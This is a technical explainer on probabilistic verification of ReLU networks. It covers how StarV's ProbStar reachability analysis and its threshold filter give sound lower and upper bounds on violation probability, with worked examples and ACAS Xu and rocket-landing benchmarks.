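# Probability-threshold filtering in neural network verification

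## What does it mean to bound the probability that a network fails?

Neural network verification is the study of how to prove that a trained network behaves as its designers require. Most verification tools check whether any allowed input leads to a forbidden output. A smaller group calculates how probable such an input is. Finding the exact probability often takes too much computation, and probability-threshold filtering is one way to reduce it. The verifier drops the parts of the calculation that carry very little probability and returns a lower and an upper bound on the probability of failure instead of a single number.

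Tran, Choi and colleagues, in *StarV*, describe a tool of the same name that passes sets of values through the network, along with the probability of each set. These sets are called probabilistic stars, or ProbStars. The tool can discard improbable sets along the way.

### A network made of linear pieces

A feedforward network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants, and applies a nonlinear function, called the activation function, to each result. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If v is the list of inputs, W the table of weights and b the list of constants, a ReLU layer computes ReLU(Wv + b).

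Each ReLU neuron is either active, when its weighted sum is positive and it outputs that sum unchanged, or inactive, when the sum is negative and it outputs zero. Once the mode of every neuron is fixed, the whole network reduces to one linear formula, f(x) = Ax + c. The inputs that produce a given pattern of modes are those that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, one per neuron, so they fill a polytope (the many-dimensional version of a polygon). A ReLU network is therefore linear on each of many polytopes, with a different A and c on each.

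For example, a network with one input x can compute the absolute value of x by adding the outputs of two hidden neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). This function has two linear pieces, f(x) = x to the right of zero and f(x) = −x to the left. Two neurons allow up to four combinations of active and inactive neurons, but these two can never both be active. In general, n neurons allow at most 2ⁿ combinations, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) warn in *Reluplex* that a solver which tries the cases one by one can create that many sub-problems.

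A safety property consists of a set X of allowed inputs, usually a box with a lower and an upper limit for each input, and a set U of forbidden outputs. *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* describes U by linear inequalities on the output, or as a union of such regions. The network is safe if its reachable set, the set of all outputs it can produce from X, does not touch U. Linear inequalities suit a piecewise linear network because, on any one piece, substituting Ax + c for the output turns a linear condition on outputs into a linear condition on inputs, so the unsafe inputs of that piece also form a polytope. For the absolute-value network, if X runs from −3 to 3 and outputs of 2 or more are forbidden, the unsafe inputs are the interval from 2 to 3 on one piece and the interval from −3 to −2 on the other.

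### From whether to how often

Qualitative verification ends in one of three verdicts: safe, unsafe or unknown. Papers often write UNSAT for safe and SAT for unsafe, because the solver searches for an input that violates the property. An "unsafe" verdict, unlike a "safe" one, leaves open how widely the network violates the property. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) observe in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* that two networks can both be judged unsafe although one misbehaves only in a small area around a single counterexample and the other in many places.

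StarV's results include two unsafe networks at opposite extremes, both of which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. One breaks its property with a probability of about nine in a million, according to StarV's exact calculation. The other breaks a different property on every piece that the tool found.

Quantitative verification puts a number on this. Given a probability distribution for the input x over the allowed set X, the violation probability is

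p = P( f(x) ∈ U ).

The pieces of the network overlap only along their borders, and for a continuous distribution borders have probability zero. So p is also a sum over pieces, where piece i is a polytope Pᵢ with its own Aᵢ and cᵢ:

p = Σᵢ P( x ∈ Pᵢ and Aᵢx + cᵢ ∈ U ).

Suppose the input of the absolute-value network follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance of drawing a number between 2 and 3 is 0.0214, and the chance of drawing one between −3 and −2 is the same, so the sum is 0.0428. (Rescaling for the fact that draws beyond ±3 do not count as inputs moves it to 0.0429.)

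Some papers count inputs, whereas this formula integrates over them. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues place a fine grid over the input box and define the violation rate as the share of grid points that violate the property. In their toy example, 8,951 of 10,201 grid points violate it, a rate of 87.7 per cent. The violation rate equals the violation probability when the input is drawn uniformly from the grid points.

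### What an interval can settle

When a verifier cannot compute p exactly, it may still be able to find two numbers ℓ and u with ℓ ≤ p ≤ u. If the analysis of the absolute-value network stops after the right-hand piece, the verifier has found 0.0214 of unsafe probability but has not examined the left half, which has probability 0.4987. That half could be anywhere from entirely safe to entirely unsafe, so the interval is wide, but p is guaranteed to lie between 0.0214 and 0.5201.

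How useful such an interval is depends on the question. If a regulator tolerates failure in one case out of ten, an upper bound below 0.1 is enough to show that a network meets the requirement, and a lower bound above 0.1 is enough to show that it doesn't. The exact probability isn't needed in either case. For the collision-avoidance network that fails about nine times in a million, StarV with filtering returned a lower bound of 0.0000039 and an upper bound of 0.054. This interval shows that the network meets the one-in-ten requirement, and its positive lower bound shows that violations exist, but it is too wide to show whether the network meets a requirement of one in a thousand. Intervals can also be used to rank networks if they do not overlap.

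Bounds on a failure probability can come with guarantees of different strength. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) gives the usual vocabulary. A verifier is sound if every proof it produces is valid and every counterexample is genuine. It is complete if it always reaches a proof or a counterexample in finite time, whatever the network. For probabilities, bounds are sound if they are certain to contain p. Sound bounds can still be uninformative, since the interval from 0 to 1 is always sound. A complete method will, given enough time, tighten its bounds until they decide the question, though Boetius and colleagues need some mild conditions to prove this of their own algorithm.

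A "probably sound" method gives valid results only with some probability fixed in advance, say 99 per cent. Methods based on random sampling are typically of this kind, and they produce a confidence interval for the violation probability p. The 99 per cent is easily confused with p, but p concerns the inputs that the network will receive, while the 99 per cent concerns the verifier's random sample. An unlucky sample gives an interval that does not contain p. Boetius and colleagues prefer bounds that hold with certainty for high-risk uses such as medicine or autonomous flight, though they acknowledge that probably sound methods gain efficiency by giving up that certainty.

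### Why the exact value is hard to get

Even deciding whether any violation exists is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues proved. This means roughly that anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Counting the violations is harder still. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari and colleagues proved it #P-complete for inputs on a finite grid, so it is as hard as counting all the ways to satisfy a logical formula. Boetius and colleagues note that computing violation probabilities in general is therefore #P-hard, since equally likely grid points are just one possible input distribution.

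Complexity theorists expect that no algorithm can compute exact violation probabilities in polynomial time, so the running time of every exact method should grow very quickly on some networks. This worst-case result does not determine which networks a verifier can handle.

Exact analysis can produce far fewer output sets than the worst case allows. The collision-avoidance networks have 300 ReLU neurons each, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, a number with 91 digits. StarV's exact analysis produced 376,352 output sets for the network with the nine-in-a-million failure rate, and 500 for the network that fails everywhere, which was analyzed on a much smaller input box. The counts are this low because a neuron that stays in the same mode across the whole input box never forces a split. *NNV3* (2026), which presents a recent version of another verification toolbox, ties the exponential growth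 in computation to the number of "unstable" activations, the ones that can take either mode. It also adds a sampling method for large networks on which exact analysis becomes intractable.

Listing pieces also requires the network to be piecewise linear. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) criticises the ProbStar method as limited to ReLU networks for this reason. That is slightly too narrow, because StarV also accepts other piecewise linear activation functions, such as the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. But the objection does hold for networks with smooth activation functions in their hidden layers.

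Bounds on p, the probability that the network fails, let a verifier stop early and still report something true. The problem remains hard, because deciding whether p is above zero is nearly the same as the NP-complete verification problem.

### Two test cases: aircraft and a rocket

Much of the evidence on filtering comes from two sets of small control networks. One set comes from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in which 45 networks replace a very large lookup table. Each network has 5 inputs, 6 hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, and 5 outputs. The inputs describe the position and motion of an intruding aircraft relative to the aircraft that carries the system. The outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", which means carry on, and for four kinds of turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. A label such as 1-6 identifies a network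 by the previous advice and the time left before the aircraft lose vertical separation.

Yang and colleagues found that 35 of the 45 networks violate at least one of the ten standard safety properties. Other groups had counted 36, and Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to numerical rounding.

The rocket-landing networks control a simulated first-stage rocket, modelled on SpaceX's Falcon 9, that must land upright on a moving barge. Yang and colleagues trained them by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error with rewards. Each network has 9 inputs: the rocket's position relative to the barge (two numbers), its velocity (two), its tilt, its rate of rotation, and the three commands the network gave at the previous step. Five hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons lead to 3 outputs, which set the main engine's power, its angle, and the side thrusters. The outputs pass through a final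 tanh function, which is smooth. This does little harm because tanh preserves signs and both rocket properties depend only on signs.

| Property | Situation | Forbidden output |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu P2 | The intruder is far away and much slower | "Clear of conflict" has the highest score, so the network ranks it as the worst advice |
| ACAS Xu P3 | The intruder is straight ahead and approaching | "Clear of conflict" has the lowest score, so the network advises it |
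| ACAS Xu P4 | The intruder is straight ahead, moving away, but slower | "Clear of conflict" has the lowest score |
| Rocket 1 | Tilt between −20° and −6°, with a rotation that makes it worse; the last commands for engine angle and side thrust were negative or zero | Neither the engine angle nor the side thrust is negative, so nothing stops the rocket tilting further right |
| Rocket 2 | The mirror image, with tilt between 6° and 20° | Neither the engine angle nor the side thrust is positive |

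Each forbidden region in the table is the set of outputs that satisfy a few linear inequalities. For example, P2 forbids outputs where the first score exceeds each of the other four.

Calculating a violation probability also requires an input distribution. In the StarV experiments, an input that may range from l to u follows a Gaussian with mean (l + u)/2 and standard deviation (u − l)/6, independently of the other inputs. The limits therefore lie three standard deviations from the mean. One input falls within its limits with probability 0.9973, and five inputs all do so with probability 0.9973⁵, or about 0.98657. Tran and colleagues list this input probability for P2 and P3. For P4 they list 0.98924, or 0.9973⁴, which fits a property that holds one input constant.

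StarV reports the probability that an input lands in the box and also violates the property. Dividing this by the probability that an input lands in the box gives the violation probability for inputs in the box. For network 1-7 under P3, StarV reports 0.98657, but the violation probability for inputs in the box is exactly 1.

This distribution is a convention and was not measured from real encounters between aircraft. The outermost tenth of an input's range, a twentieth at each end, would hold 10 per cent of the probability if all values were equally likely, but it holds about 0.4 per cent under the Gaussian. A network that fails only near the edges of the box will therefore look much safer under the Gaussian than under a uniform distribution. Assuming independence is also a simplification, since the speed and heading of two aircraft on a collision course are related.

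## How is the exact violation probability computed?

Given an input box and a distribution, an exact verifier has to find every linear piece of the network and calculate how much probability falls on the unsafe part of each. The ProbStar method transforms the set of allowed inputs in one pass through the layers, splitting it in two wherever a neuron can be either active or inactive. The method records the inequalities that led to each fragment so that it can calculate the fragment's probability at the end.

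The underlying representation is the star set, which Bak and Duggirala used in 2017 to analyse large linear control systems. Two years later, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues adapted it to ReLU networks in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*. In a 2023 paper at HSCC, a conference on hybrid systems, Tran and several co-authors added probabilities and implemented the method in StarV. A paper on StarV followed in 2025 at CAV, a verification conference.

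### Star sets

A star set consists of all points x of the form

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, where Cα ≤ d.

The point c is the centre, and the basis vectors v₁ to vₘ are the columns of the basis matrix V, so the formula shortens to x = c + Vα. The coefficients α = (α₁, …, αₘ) can take any values that satisfy the predicate, which is the set of linear inequalities Cα ≤ d. The predicate defines a polytope in the space of the coefficients, and c and V map that polytope into the space of x. Any bounded polytope can take this form. For the square with corners at (±1, ±1), c is the origin, V is the identity matrix, and the predicate requires α₁ and α₂ to lie between −1 and 1.

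Two operations on stars are enough for a ReLU network. The first is the affine map, which multiplies by a weight matrix W and adds constants b. Since W(c + Vα) + b = (Wc + b) + (WV)α, the result is a star with centre Wc + b, basis matrix WV and the same predicate. The second is intersection with a half-space, the set of points x that satisfy one linear inequality h·x ≤ g. Substituting c + Vα for x gives (hV)α ≤ g − h·c, which the verifier adds to the predicate, leaving c and V unchanged.

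Both operations take little computation. An earlier method stored each polytope as a list of inequalities on x itself, which makes affine maps slow to compute. On 17 ACAS Xu problems, Tran and colleagues found that exact analysis with stars was on average more than 70 times as fast as the earlier method, which hit its one-hour limit on seven of the problems.

### Adding a Gaussian

A ProbStar is a star whose coefficients α follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Tran (2025), in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*, writes it as ⟨c, V, P, N⟩, with P for the predicate and N for the distribution, and defines its probability as

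Pr(X) = P( Cα ≤ d ), with α ~ N(μ, Σ).

The right-hand side doesn't include c or V because they only determine where the values lie. The probability of those values depends on the predicate and the Gaussian. If the two coefficients of the square are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each lies between −1 and 1 with probability 0.6827, so the square has probability 0.6827², or 0.4661.

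The input boxes for ACAS Xu can be written in the same form. The centre holds the midpoints of the five input ranges, V is a diagonal matrix of the five standard deviations, and each αᵢ is a standard Gaussian variable restricted to values between −3 and 3. The probability of this ProbStar is the input probability, about 0.98657. Tran and colleagues describe the distribution in StarV as a truncated Gaussian because the predicate cuts off the tails, but the tool does not rescale the remaining probability to 1.

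The probability of a box is easy to compute because it is a product of one-dimensional probabilities, which standard software evaluates with the error function. After a few layers, the predicate describes a polytope with slanted faces, for which no comparable formula exists. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) simplifies the region of integration by rewriting the probability of a linear piece as a Gaussian integral over an orthant, a region in which every coordinate has a fixed sign. This integral still needs a numerical method, so an "exact" analysis examines every piece, but its final probabilities carry a numerical error.

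### How a set moves through a layer

A layer first applies its weights and constants, which changes c and V as above. The verifier then treats the neurons one at a time. The input to neuron i is

zᵢ = cᵢ + Vᵢα,

where cᵢ is the i-th entry of the centre and Vᵢ is the i-th row of the basis matrix. To find the smallest and largest values of zᵢ, the verifier solves two linear programs, which are optimisation problems with a linear objective and linear constraints.

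If zᵢ is never negative, the ReLU leaves the set unchanged. If zᵢ is never positive, the neuron always outputs zero, so the verifier sets cᵢ and the row Vᵢ to zero. If zᵢ can take both signs, the verifier makes two copies of the set. The active copy gains the inequality −Vᵢα ≤ cᵢ, which is equivalent to zᵢ ≥ 0. The inactive copy gains Vᵢα ≤ −cᵢ, and the verifier then sets its cᵢ and Vᵢ to zero.

Suppose the square is the input to a pair of ReLU neurons. The first neuron cuts it down the middle. The right half doesn't change, and the left half collapses onto the vertical segment from (0, −1) to (0, 1). The second neuron then cuts both of these sets, which leaves four: a smaller square with corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1), a horizontal segment, a vertical segment, and the point (0, 0), which is the output whenever both inputs are negative.

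Each of the four has probability 0.1165, a quarter of the original 0.4661. The single point is therefore as probable as the smaller square, although it has no area. Its probability can't be calculated from the shape of the output set alone, but it can be calculated from the point's ProbStar, whose predicate still describes a quarter of the original square in the space of α.

### Why the probabilities add up

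Write Q for the polytope of coefficients that satisfy the parent's predicate. Splitting on neuron i cuts Q along the hyperplane cᵢ + Vᵢα = 0. Both halves keep the same coefficients α with the same Gaussian distribution, and they overlap only on the hyperplane itself. A Gaussian with a full-rank covariance matrix gives a hyperplane probability zero, so

P(Q) = P(Q and zᵢ ≥ 0) + P(Q and zᵢ ≤ 0).

The argument requires Vᵢ to be nonzero, because otherwise the equation does not define a hyperplane. If Vᵢ is zero, the verifier never splits on zᵢ, because zᵢ is then constant and cannot take both signs.

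Affine maps do not change the predicate and each split preserves the total probability, so the probabilities of all the output sets sum to the input probability. In StarV's results for network 1-7 under P3, where every output set is unsafe, the combined probability of the sets matches the input probability to all six published digits, as expected. The same is true of the 471 output sets of network 1-9 under P4.

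Two output sets can overlap without any double counting because probabilities are assigned to inputs. Both pieces of the absolute-value network produce the outputs from 0 to 3, but one does so from positive inputs and the other from negative inputs, and these two sets of inputs meet only at zero.

The same principle works for distributions other than the Gaussian. In *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025) prove that the distribution of a ReLU network's output is a sum of integrals over the network's linear pieces. They assume that the input density is piecewise polynomial on a box. They cut each piece into simplices (triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts), over which they can integrate the polynomials exactly. They demonstrate this on a 12-neuron network that classifies irises from two measurements.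 A Gaussian density is not a polynomial, so using their method on StarV's problems would require approximating the density first.

### From output sets to a violation probability

At the last layer the verifier holds a list of output sets, each with its own cⱼ, Vⱼ and predicate Cⱼα ≤ dⱼ. Let the forbidden region U consist of the outputs y that satisfy Gy ≤ h. Substituting cⱼ + Vⱼα for y gives the inequalities GVⱼα ≤ h − Gcⱼ, and the verifier appends them to the predicate. If no α satisfies the longer list, which a linear program can establish, that output set is safe. Otherwise the verifier calculates the probability of the remaining polytope. The total is

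Σⱼ P( Cⱼα ≤ dⱼ and GVⱼα ≤ h − Gcⱼ ).

For the square, suppose the property forbids a first output of 0.5 or more. Only the smaller square and the horizontal segment reach that region. For each, α₁ must lie between 0.5 and 1, which has probability 0.1499, and α₂ must fall in a range of probability 0.3413. Each set therefore contributes a probability of 0.0512, and the two together give 0.1023. Dividing by the input probability of 0.4661 gives a violation probability of 0.2195 for inputs in the square.

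If U is a union of overlapping regions, the verifier must also avoid counting the overlap twice. This problem does not arise for P2, P3 and P4, because each has a single forbidden region.

Each longer predicate, combined with the centre and basis matrix of the original input set, also describes a polytope of inputs that violate the property. Together these polytopes contain every counterexample. Tran and colleagues tested this on ACAS Xu network 2-8 with a modified version of P3. Of the 421 output sets, 60 reached the forbidden region, and building the complete set of counterexamples from them took just under a second. They point out that finding every counterexample is much harder than finding one, which random simulation can often do quickly.

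### What exact analysis costs

Each unstable neuron can double the number of sets, so n unstable neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ. Splitting also makes the individual sets more complicated, though more slowly, by adding inequalities. It never adds coefficients, so a set in an ACAS Xu network still has only five at the last layer. Under P2, the set's predicate has at most 314 inequalities: ten from the input box, one for each of the 300 neurons and four from the forbidden region.

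In practice the number of sets stays far below the worst case, partly because splitting on one neuron can determine the sign of other neurons' inputs. In the absolute-value network, the hidden neurons receive α and −α, and both can take either sign when α runs from −3 to 3. Once the verifier has restricted α to positive values, −α must be negative, so the second neuron needs no split. The algorithm that Tran and colleagues published does not take full advantage of this, because it calculates the ranges only once, at the start of each layer. It may therefore produce an extra set that contains only α = 0. This set takes time to process but has probability zero, so it does not affect the answer.

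Kofnov and colleagues cite an upper bound on the number of linear pieces that grows like w^(nL), where w is the width of the widest layer, n is the number of inputs and L is the number of layers. For a network with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, this is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹, ignoring constant factors. That is far below the 2³⁰⁰ conceivable activation patterns, but still far more than any computer could list. Because the number of inputs is in the exponent, the bound helps explain why exact analysis suits networks with few inputs better than networks with many.

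Exact analysis of network 1-6 under P2, the hardest of StarV's published examples, took 1,287 seconds on 16 processor cores. Of the 376,352 output sets, 80,621 reached the forbidden region, and StarV had to compute a separate polytope probability for each of those. Network 1-7 under P3 had 500 output sets and took 7.5 seconds.

More than a fifth of the output sets of network 1-6 are unsafe, yet the violations have a combined probability of about nine in a million. The average output set has a probability of about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶, while the average unsafe part has a probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, more than 20,000 times smaller. The number of unsafe sets is therefore a poor guide to the violation probability, and much of the verifier's computation seems to go into sets that hardly affect the result.

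It is harder to tell how much of the running time is spent calculating probabilities. Tran and colleagues compare StarV with NNV, which also searches for all counterexamples but does not calculate probabilities. NNV took 13,740 seconds on network 1-6, more than ten times as long as StarV, but only 0.94 seconds on network 1-7, about an eighth of StarV's time. Differences between the two implementations evidently affect the running time as much as the extra calculation does. Marabou and nnenum took 167 and 1.6 seconds on network 1-6 because they stop at the first counterexample, which is enough for an "unsafe" verdict but not for a probability.

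A verifier can process different sets in parallel because none depends on another. In the 2019 experiments with ordinary stars, a problem on network 2-8 took 790 seconds on one core and 80 seconds on ten. Extra cores cannot offset exponential growth, however. The same experiments included digit-recognition networks with 784 inputs, one for each pixel. On a network of 140 neurons, exact analysis proved that the classification of one image was stable when every pixel changed by up to 0.0058, but it ran out of memory for larger changes. On networks with 250 or more neurons, it exceeded the one-hour limit. Exact ProbStar analysis splits sets in the same way and must also integrate, so it should run into the same limits.

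*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) surveys several alternatives to splitting layer by layer for listing the pieces, including algorithms that start from one linear region and move outward through its neighbours. These may find the pieces more efficiently, but any method that visits every piece takes at least as many steps as there are pieces.

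### Which activation functions work

For quantitative analysis, StarV supports ReLU, leaky ReLU and two saturating functions, Satlin and Satlins. The functions other than ReLU need only small changes to the splitting step. With leaky ReLU, the verifier multiplies the entry and row of an inactive neuron by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. Satlin outputs 0 for negative inputs, leaves inputs between 0 and 1 unchanged, and outputs 1 for larger inputs. A neuron whose input range crosses both 0 and 1 therefore splits the set into three parts, and the middle part gains two inequalities. Satlins works the same way with limits of −1 and 1.

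All of these functions consist of straight segments, which the method requires. On a straight segment, a neuron's output is still a constant plus a linear function of α, so the verifier can compute a new centre c and basis matrix V. A sigmoid or tanh neuron curves the set, and no choice of c and V describes a curved set exactly. Splitting the set doesn't help, because each piece is still curved. StarV accepts sigmoid and tanh networks for qualitative verification, where it can replace a curved set with a larger star that contains it.

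Kofnov and colleagues extend their probability calculation to smooth activation functions by placing piecewise linear functions just above and just below each one. This yields two ReLU networks whose outputs enclose the original network's output. Analyzing both networks exactly gives upper and lower bounds on the distribution of that output. Adding segments to the piecewise linear functions tightens the bounds but gives the verifier more places to split.

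## How does the threshold filter work, and why do its bounds hold?

Most of the output sets that exact analysis builds for ACAS Xu network 1-6 have very little probability. Tran and colleagues offer a threshold filter in StarV as an alternative to exact verification. The user chooses a threshold p_f, and the tool removes every intermediate reachable set whose probability is below p_f instead of following it to the output.

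Their paper calls this both "approximate" and "over-approximate" verification. The second term can mislead, because over-approximation usually means replacing a set with a larger, simpler one that contains it. The sets that pass the filter are the same ones exact analysis would build, not enlarged versions of them. The approximation comes only from what the verifier assumes about the sets it has dropped.

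### The algorithm

The filter adds one step to exact analysis. After a layer transforms and splits the sets, the verifier calculates the probability of each resulting set. It drops the sets whose probability is below p_f, adds their probability to a running total D (the discarded mass), and passes the others to the next layer.

```
D ← 0
S ← [input set]

for each layer of the network:
    T ← all sets that the layer produces from the sets in S
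    S ← empty list
    for each set s in T:
        q ← probability of s
        if q < p_f:
            D ← D + q
        else:
            add s to S

L ← 0
for each set s in S:
    L ← L + probability of the part of s with forbidden outputs

return L as the lower bound and L + D as the upper bound
```

The number q is the ProbStar probability P(Cα ≤ d), which the verifier can calculate at any depth in the network.

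It is also the probability of the whole set, including both its safe and unsafe parts. Halfway through the network, the verifier has not yet computed which outputs the set leads to, so the filter treats a set full of violations the same as an equally probable set with none.

The verifier can still process the sets in parallel because it compares each set with the same fixed threshold and never with the other sets. Each processor core can keep its own subtotal of D, and the verifier adds the subtotals at the end.

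With p_f = 0, the condition q < p_f never holds, so D stays at zero and both bounds equal the exact answer. Even a tiny positive threshold is useful because splitting can produce sets of probability zero, such as the set containing only α = 0 in the absolute-value network. The filter removes these sets without widening the interval.

### A network with one input

Suppose x follows a standard Gaussian distribution, only values from −3 to 3 count as inputs, and the network computes

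y = ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2) − ReLU(−x − 2).

Outputs of 0.5 or more are forbidden. The input ProbStar has centre 0, a single basis vector equal to 1, and the predicate −3 ≤ α ≤ 3, so x equals α. The ProbStar's probability is 0.9973.

The three hidden neurons receive x − 1, x − 2 and −x − 2, which change sign at x = 1, 2 and −2. Splitting on x − 1 gives the intervals from −3 to 1 and from 1 to 3. Splitting on x − 2 then cuts the right-hand interval at 2, and splitting on −x − 2 cuts the left-hand interval at −2. This leaves four sets at the end of the layer.

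| Inputs x | Output y | Probability of the set | Unsafe inputs | Unsafe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to −2 | x + 2 | 0.0214 | none | 0 |
| −2 to 1 | 0 | 0.8186 | none | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | x − 1 | 0.1359 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.0441 |
| 2 to 3 | 2x − 3 | 0.0214 | 2 to 3 | 0.0214 |

The network is unsafe exactly when x is at least 1.5, and the exact answer is 0.0441 + 0.0214 = 0.0655.

When p_f is 0.05, the verifier discards the two outer sets, which each have probability 0.0214, so D is 0.0428. Of the two remaining sets, only the one from 1 to 2 reaches the forbidden region, so L is 0.0441. The exact answer therefore lies between the bounds 0.0441 and 0.0869. One discarded set is entirely safe and the other entirely unsafe, but the upper bound has to allow for both being unsafe.

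Raising p_f to 0.2 also removes the set from 1 to 2, leaving only the set from −2 to 1. The output on that set is always 0, so L is 0. D is now 0.1787, so the bounds are 0 and 0.1787. With p_f = 0.01, every set passes the filter and the result is exact.

| Threshold p_f | Surviving inputs | D | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.0214 | −3 to 3 | 0 | 0.0655 | 0.0655 |
| above 0.0214, up to 0.1359 | −2 to 2 | 0.0428 | 0.0441 | 0.0869 |
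| above 0.1359, up to 0.8186 | −2 to 1 | 0.1787 | 0 | 0.1787 |
| above 0.8186 | none | 0.9973 | 0 | 0.9973 |

The bounds change only when the threshold crosses the probability of some set, so a threshold of 0.03 gives the same interval as one of 0.13. In this example, the exact answer at p_f = 0.05 is in the middle of the interval because exactly half of the discarded mass is unsafe. This is a coincidence, and the midpoint is not an estimate of the violation probability. For network 1-6 under P2, the exact value is almost at the bottom of the interval.

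These figures follow StarV's convention. Dividing them by the input probability, 0.9973, gives a violation probability of 0.0656 for inputs in the range, and bounds of 0.0442 and 0.0871 when p_f = 0.05.

### Why the bounds hold

The proof relies on the fact that, at every stage, the sets still in the list and the sets already discarded together cover all the allowed inputs and overlap only on borders of probability zero.

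The statement is true at the start, when the list contains only the input set. Affine maps do not change predicates, and each split divides a predicate into two parts that meet only on a hyperplane. The filter then moves some sets out of the list without altering them. So if the statement holds before a layer, it also holds after that layer, and therefore at the output.

Write S₁, …, Sₖ for the regions of input space that belong to the surviving sets and R₁, …, Rₘ for those that belong to the discarded sets. Adding up the violations region by region gives

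p = Σⱼ P( x ∈ Sⱼ and f(x) ∈ U ) + Σᵢ P( x ∈ Rᵢ and f(x) ∈ U ).

The sum over the surviving regions is L, which the verifier has calculated. It has not calculated the sum over the discarded regions, but each term in that sum is at least 0 and at most P(x ∈ Rᵢ), and those probabilities add up to D. So

L ≤ p ≤ L + D.

p equals L if every discarded input is safe and L + D if every one is unsafe, so no narrower interval follows from L and D alone. Tightening the bounds requires more information about the discarded regions.

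The bounds are sound, rather than just holding with high confidence, because the argument doesn't rely on random sampling. It also works for any distribution that gives borders probability zero, not only the Gaussian. But the proof assumes exact values for L and D, which a tool has to calculate numerically. In StarV's results for network 1-7 under P3, the "exact" value of 0.986574 is slightly above the filtered upper bound of 0.985307.

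The lower bound requires that the surviving regions do not overlap, since otherwise L could include some violations twice. The upper bound requires that the surviving and discarded regions together leave no gaps, since neither L nor D would include a violation in a gap.

The upper bound is also the total probability of the inputs that the verifier has not proved safe. In the example with p_f = 0.05, the survivors contain safe inputs from −2 to 1.5, with probability 0.9104. Subtracting this from the input probability of 0.9973 gives 0.0869, the same upper bound as before.

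*A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks* (Goubault and Putot, 2024) uses a more general form of the same reasoning. It represents uncertain quantities with Dempster-Shafer structures, which assign a probability weight to each set in a collection without specifying how the weight is distributed within the set. The probability of an event is then at least the total weight of the sets contained in the event, and at most the total weight of the sets that intersect it.

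The filter's output fits this scheme if the verifier splits each surviving set into a safe part and an unsafe part. The unsafe parts lie inside the event "the network violates the property", so their total weight, L, counts towards both bounds. The safe parts lie outside the event and count towards neither. A discarded set might overlap the event, so its weight counts only towards the upper bound. The lower bound is therefore L and the upper bound is L + D, where D is the total weight of the discarded sets.

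StarV treats inputs outside the allowed box the same way. Besides the bounds for the box, it reports a minimum and a maximum for the whole untruncated Gaussian. Because it has not analyzed the inputs outside the box, the minimum is still L, and the maximum is L + D plus the entire probability of those inputs. For network 1-6 under P2 with p_f = 10⁻⁵, this raises the upper bound from 0.0538 to 0.0673.

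### What happens without the discarded mass

A tool that dropped improbable sets without recording their probability would still have a valid lower bound, because dropping sets can only remove violations from the count. But it would have no useful upper bound. With p_f = 0.2 in the example, the tool would examine the interval from −2 to 1, find no violation, and perhaps report that the network is safe, even though the network fails with probability 0.0656 on the allowed inputs.

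Treating L as an estimate is risky for the same reason. L is never too high, whereas an estimate from random sampling can be too high or too low. For network 1-6 under P2, StarV's filtered lower bound is less than half of the violation probability.

The verifier can also compute D at the end by subtracting the total probability of the surviving sets from the input probability. In the example with p_f = 0.05, the surviving sets have probabilities 0.8186 and 0.1359, and 0.9973 − 0.8186 − 0.1359 is again 0.0428. Any difference between this result and a running total must come from numerical error.

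### Filtering earlier or later

Tran and colleagues describe the filter as acting on intermediate sets in the layers. The pseudocode above checks the sets at the end of each layer, but a verifier could also check after every neuron, or only after every second layer. The choice affects the amount of work but not the bounds.

Splitting only adds inequalities to a predicate, so a set can never be more probable than the set it came from. Once a set falls below the threshold, all its descendants do too. A verifier that filters late builds those descendants and then discards them one by one. Their probabilities sum to that of their common ancestor, so D is the same as if the verifier had discarded the ancestor.

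The example shows this with p_f = 0.2. Splitting on x − 1 produces the interval from 1 to 3, which has probability 0.1573. A verifier that filters after each neuron discards this interval before splitting it further. A verifier that filters only at the end of the layer first cuts the interval at 2, then discards two sets with probabilities 0.1359 and 0.0214, which add up to 0.1573.

If the verifier also applies the filter after the last layer that splits sets, it keeps exactly the output sets from the exact analysis that have probability at least p_f. Lowering the threshold therefore cannot lower the lower bound or raise the upper bound. Before a set passes the filter, it adds nothing to the lower bound and its whole probability to the upper bound. Once it passes, it adds only the probability of its unsafe part to each.

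### What the filter saves

When the verifier discards a set, it never builds that set's descendants. It avoids the linear programs that would find each neuron's range, the memory for the resulting sets, the check against the forbidden region, and the final probability calculations. Discarding a set earlier avoids more of this work. In an ACAS Xu network, a set discarded after the first hidden layer would otherwise have passed through 250 more ReLU neurons, any of which might have split it.

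The threshold also puts a ceiling on the number of survivors. They overlap only on borders, each has probability at least p_f, and together they cannot exceed the input probability. There can therefore be at most

(input probability) / p_f

of them after any filtering step, however large the network is. For P2 with p_f = 10⁻⁵ the ceiling is 0.98657 / 0.00001, or about 98,657 sets. StarV ended its filtered analysis of network 1-6 with 4,874.

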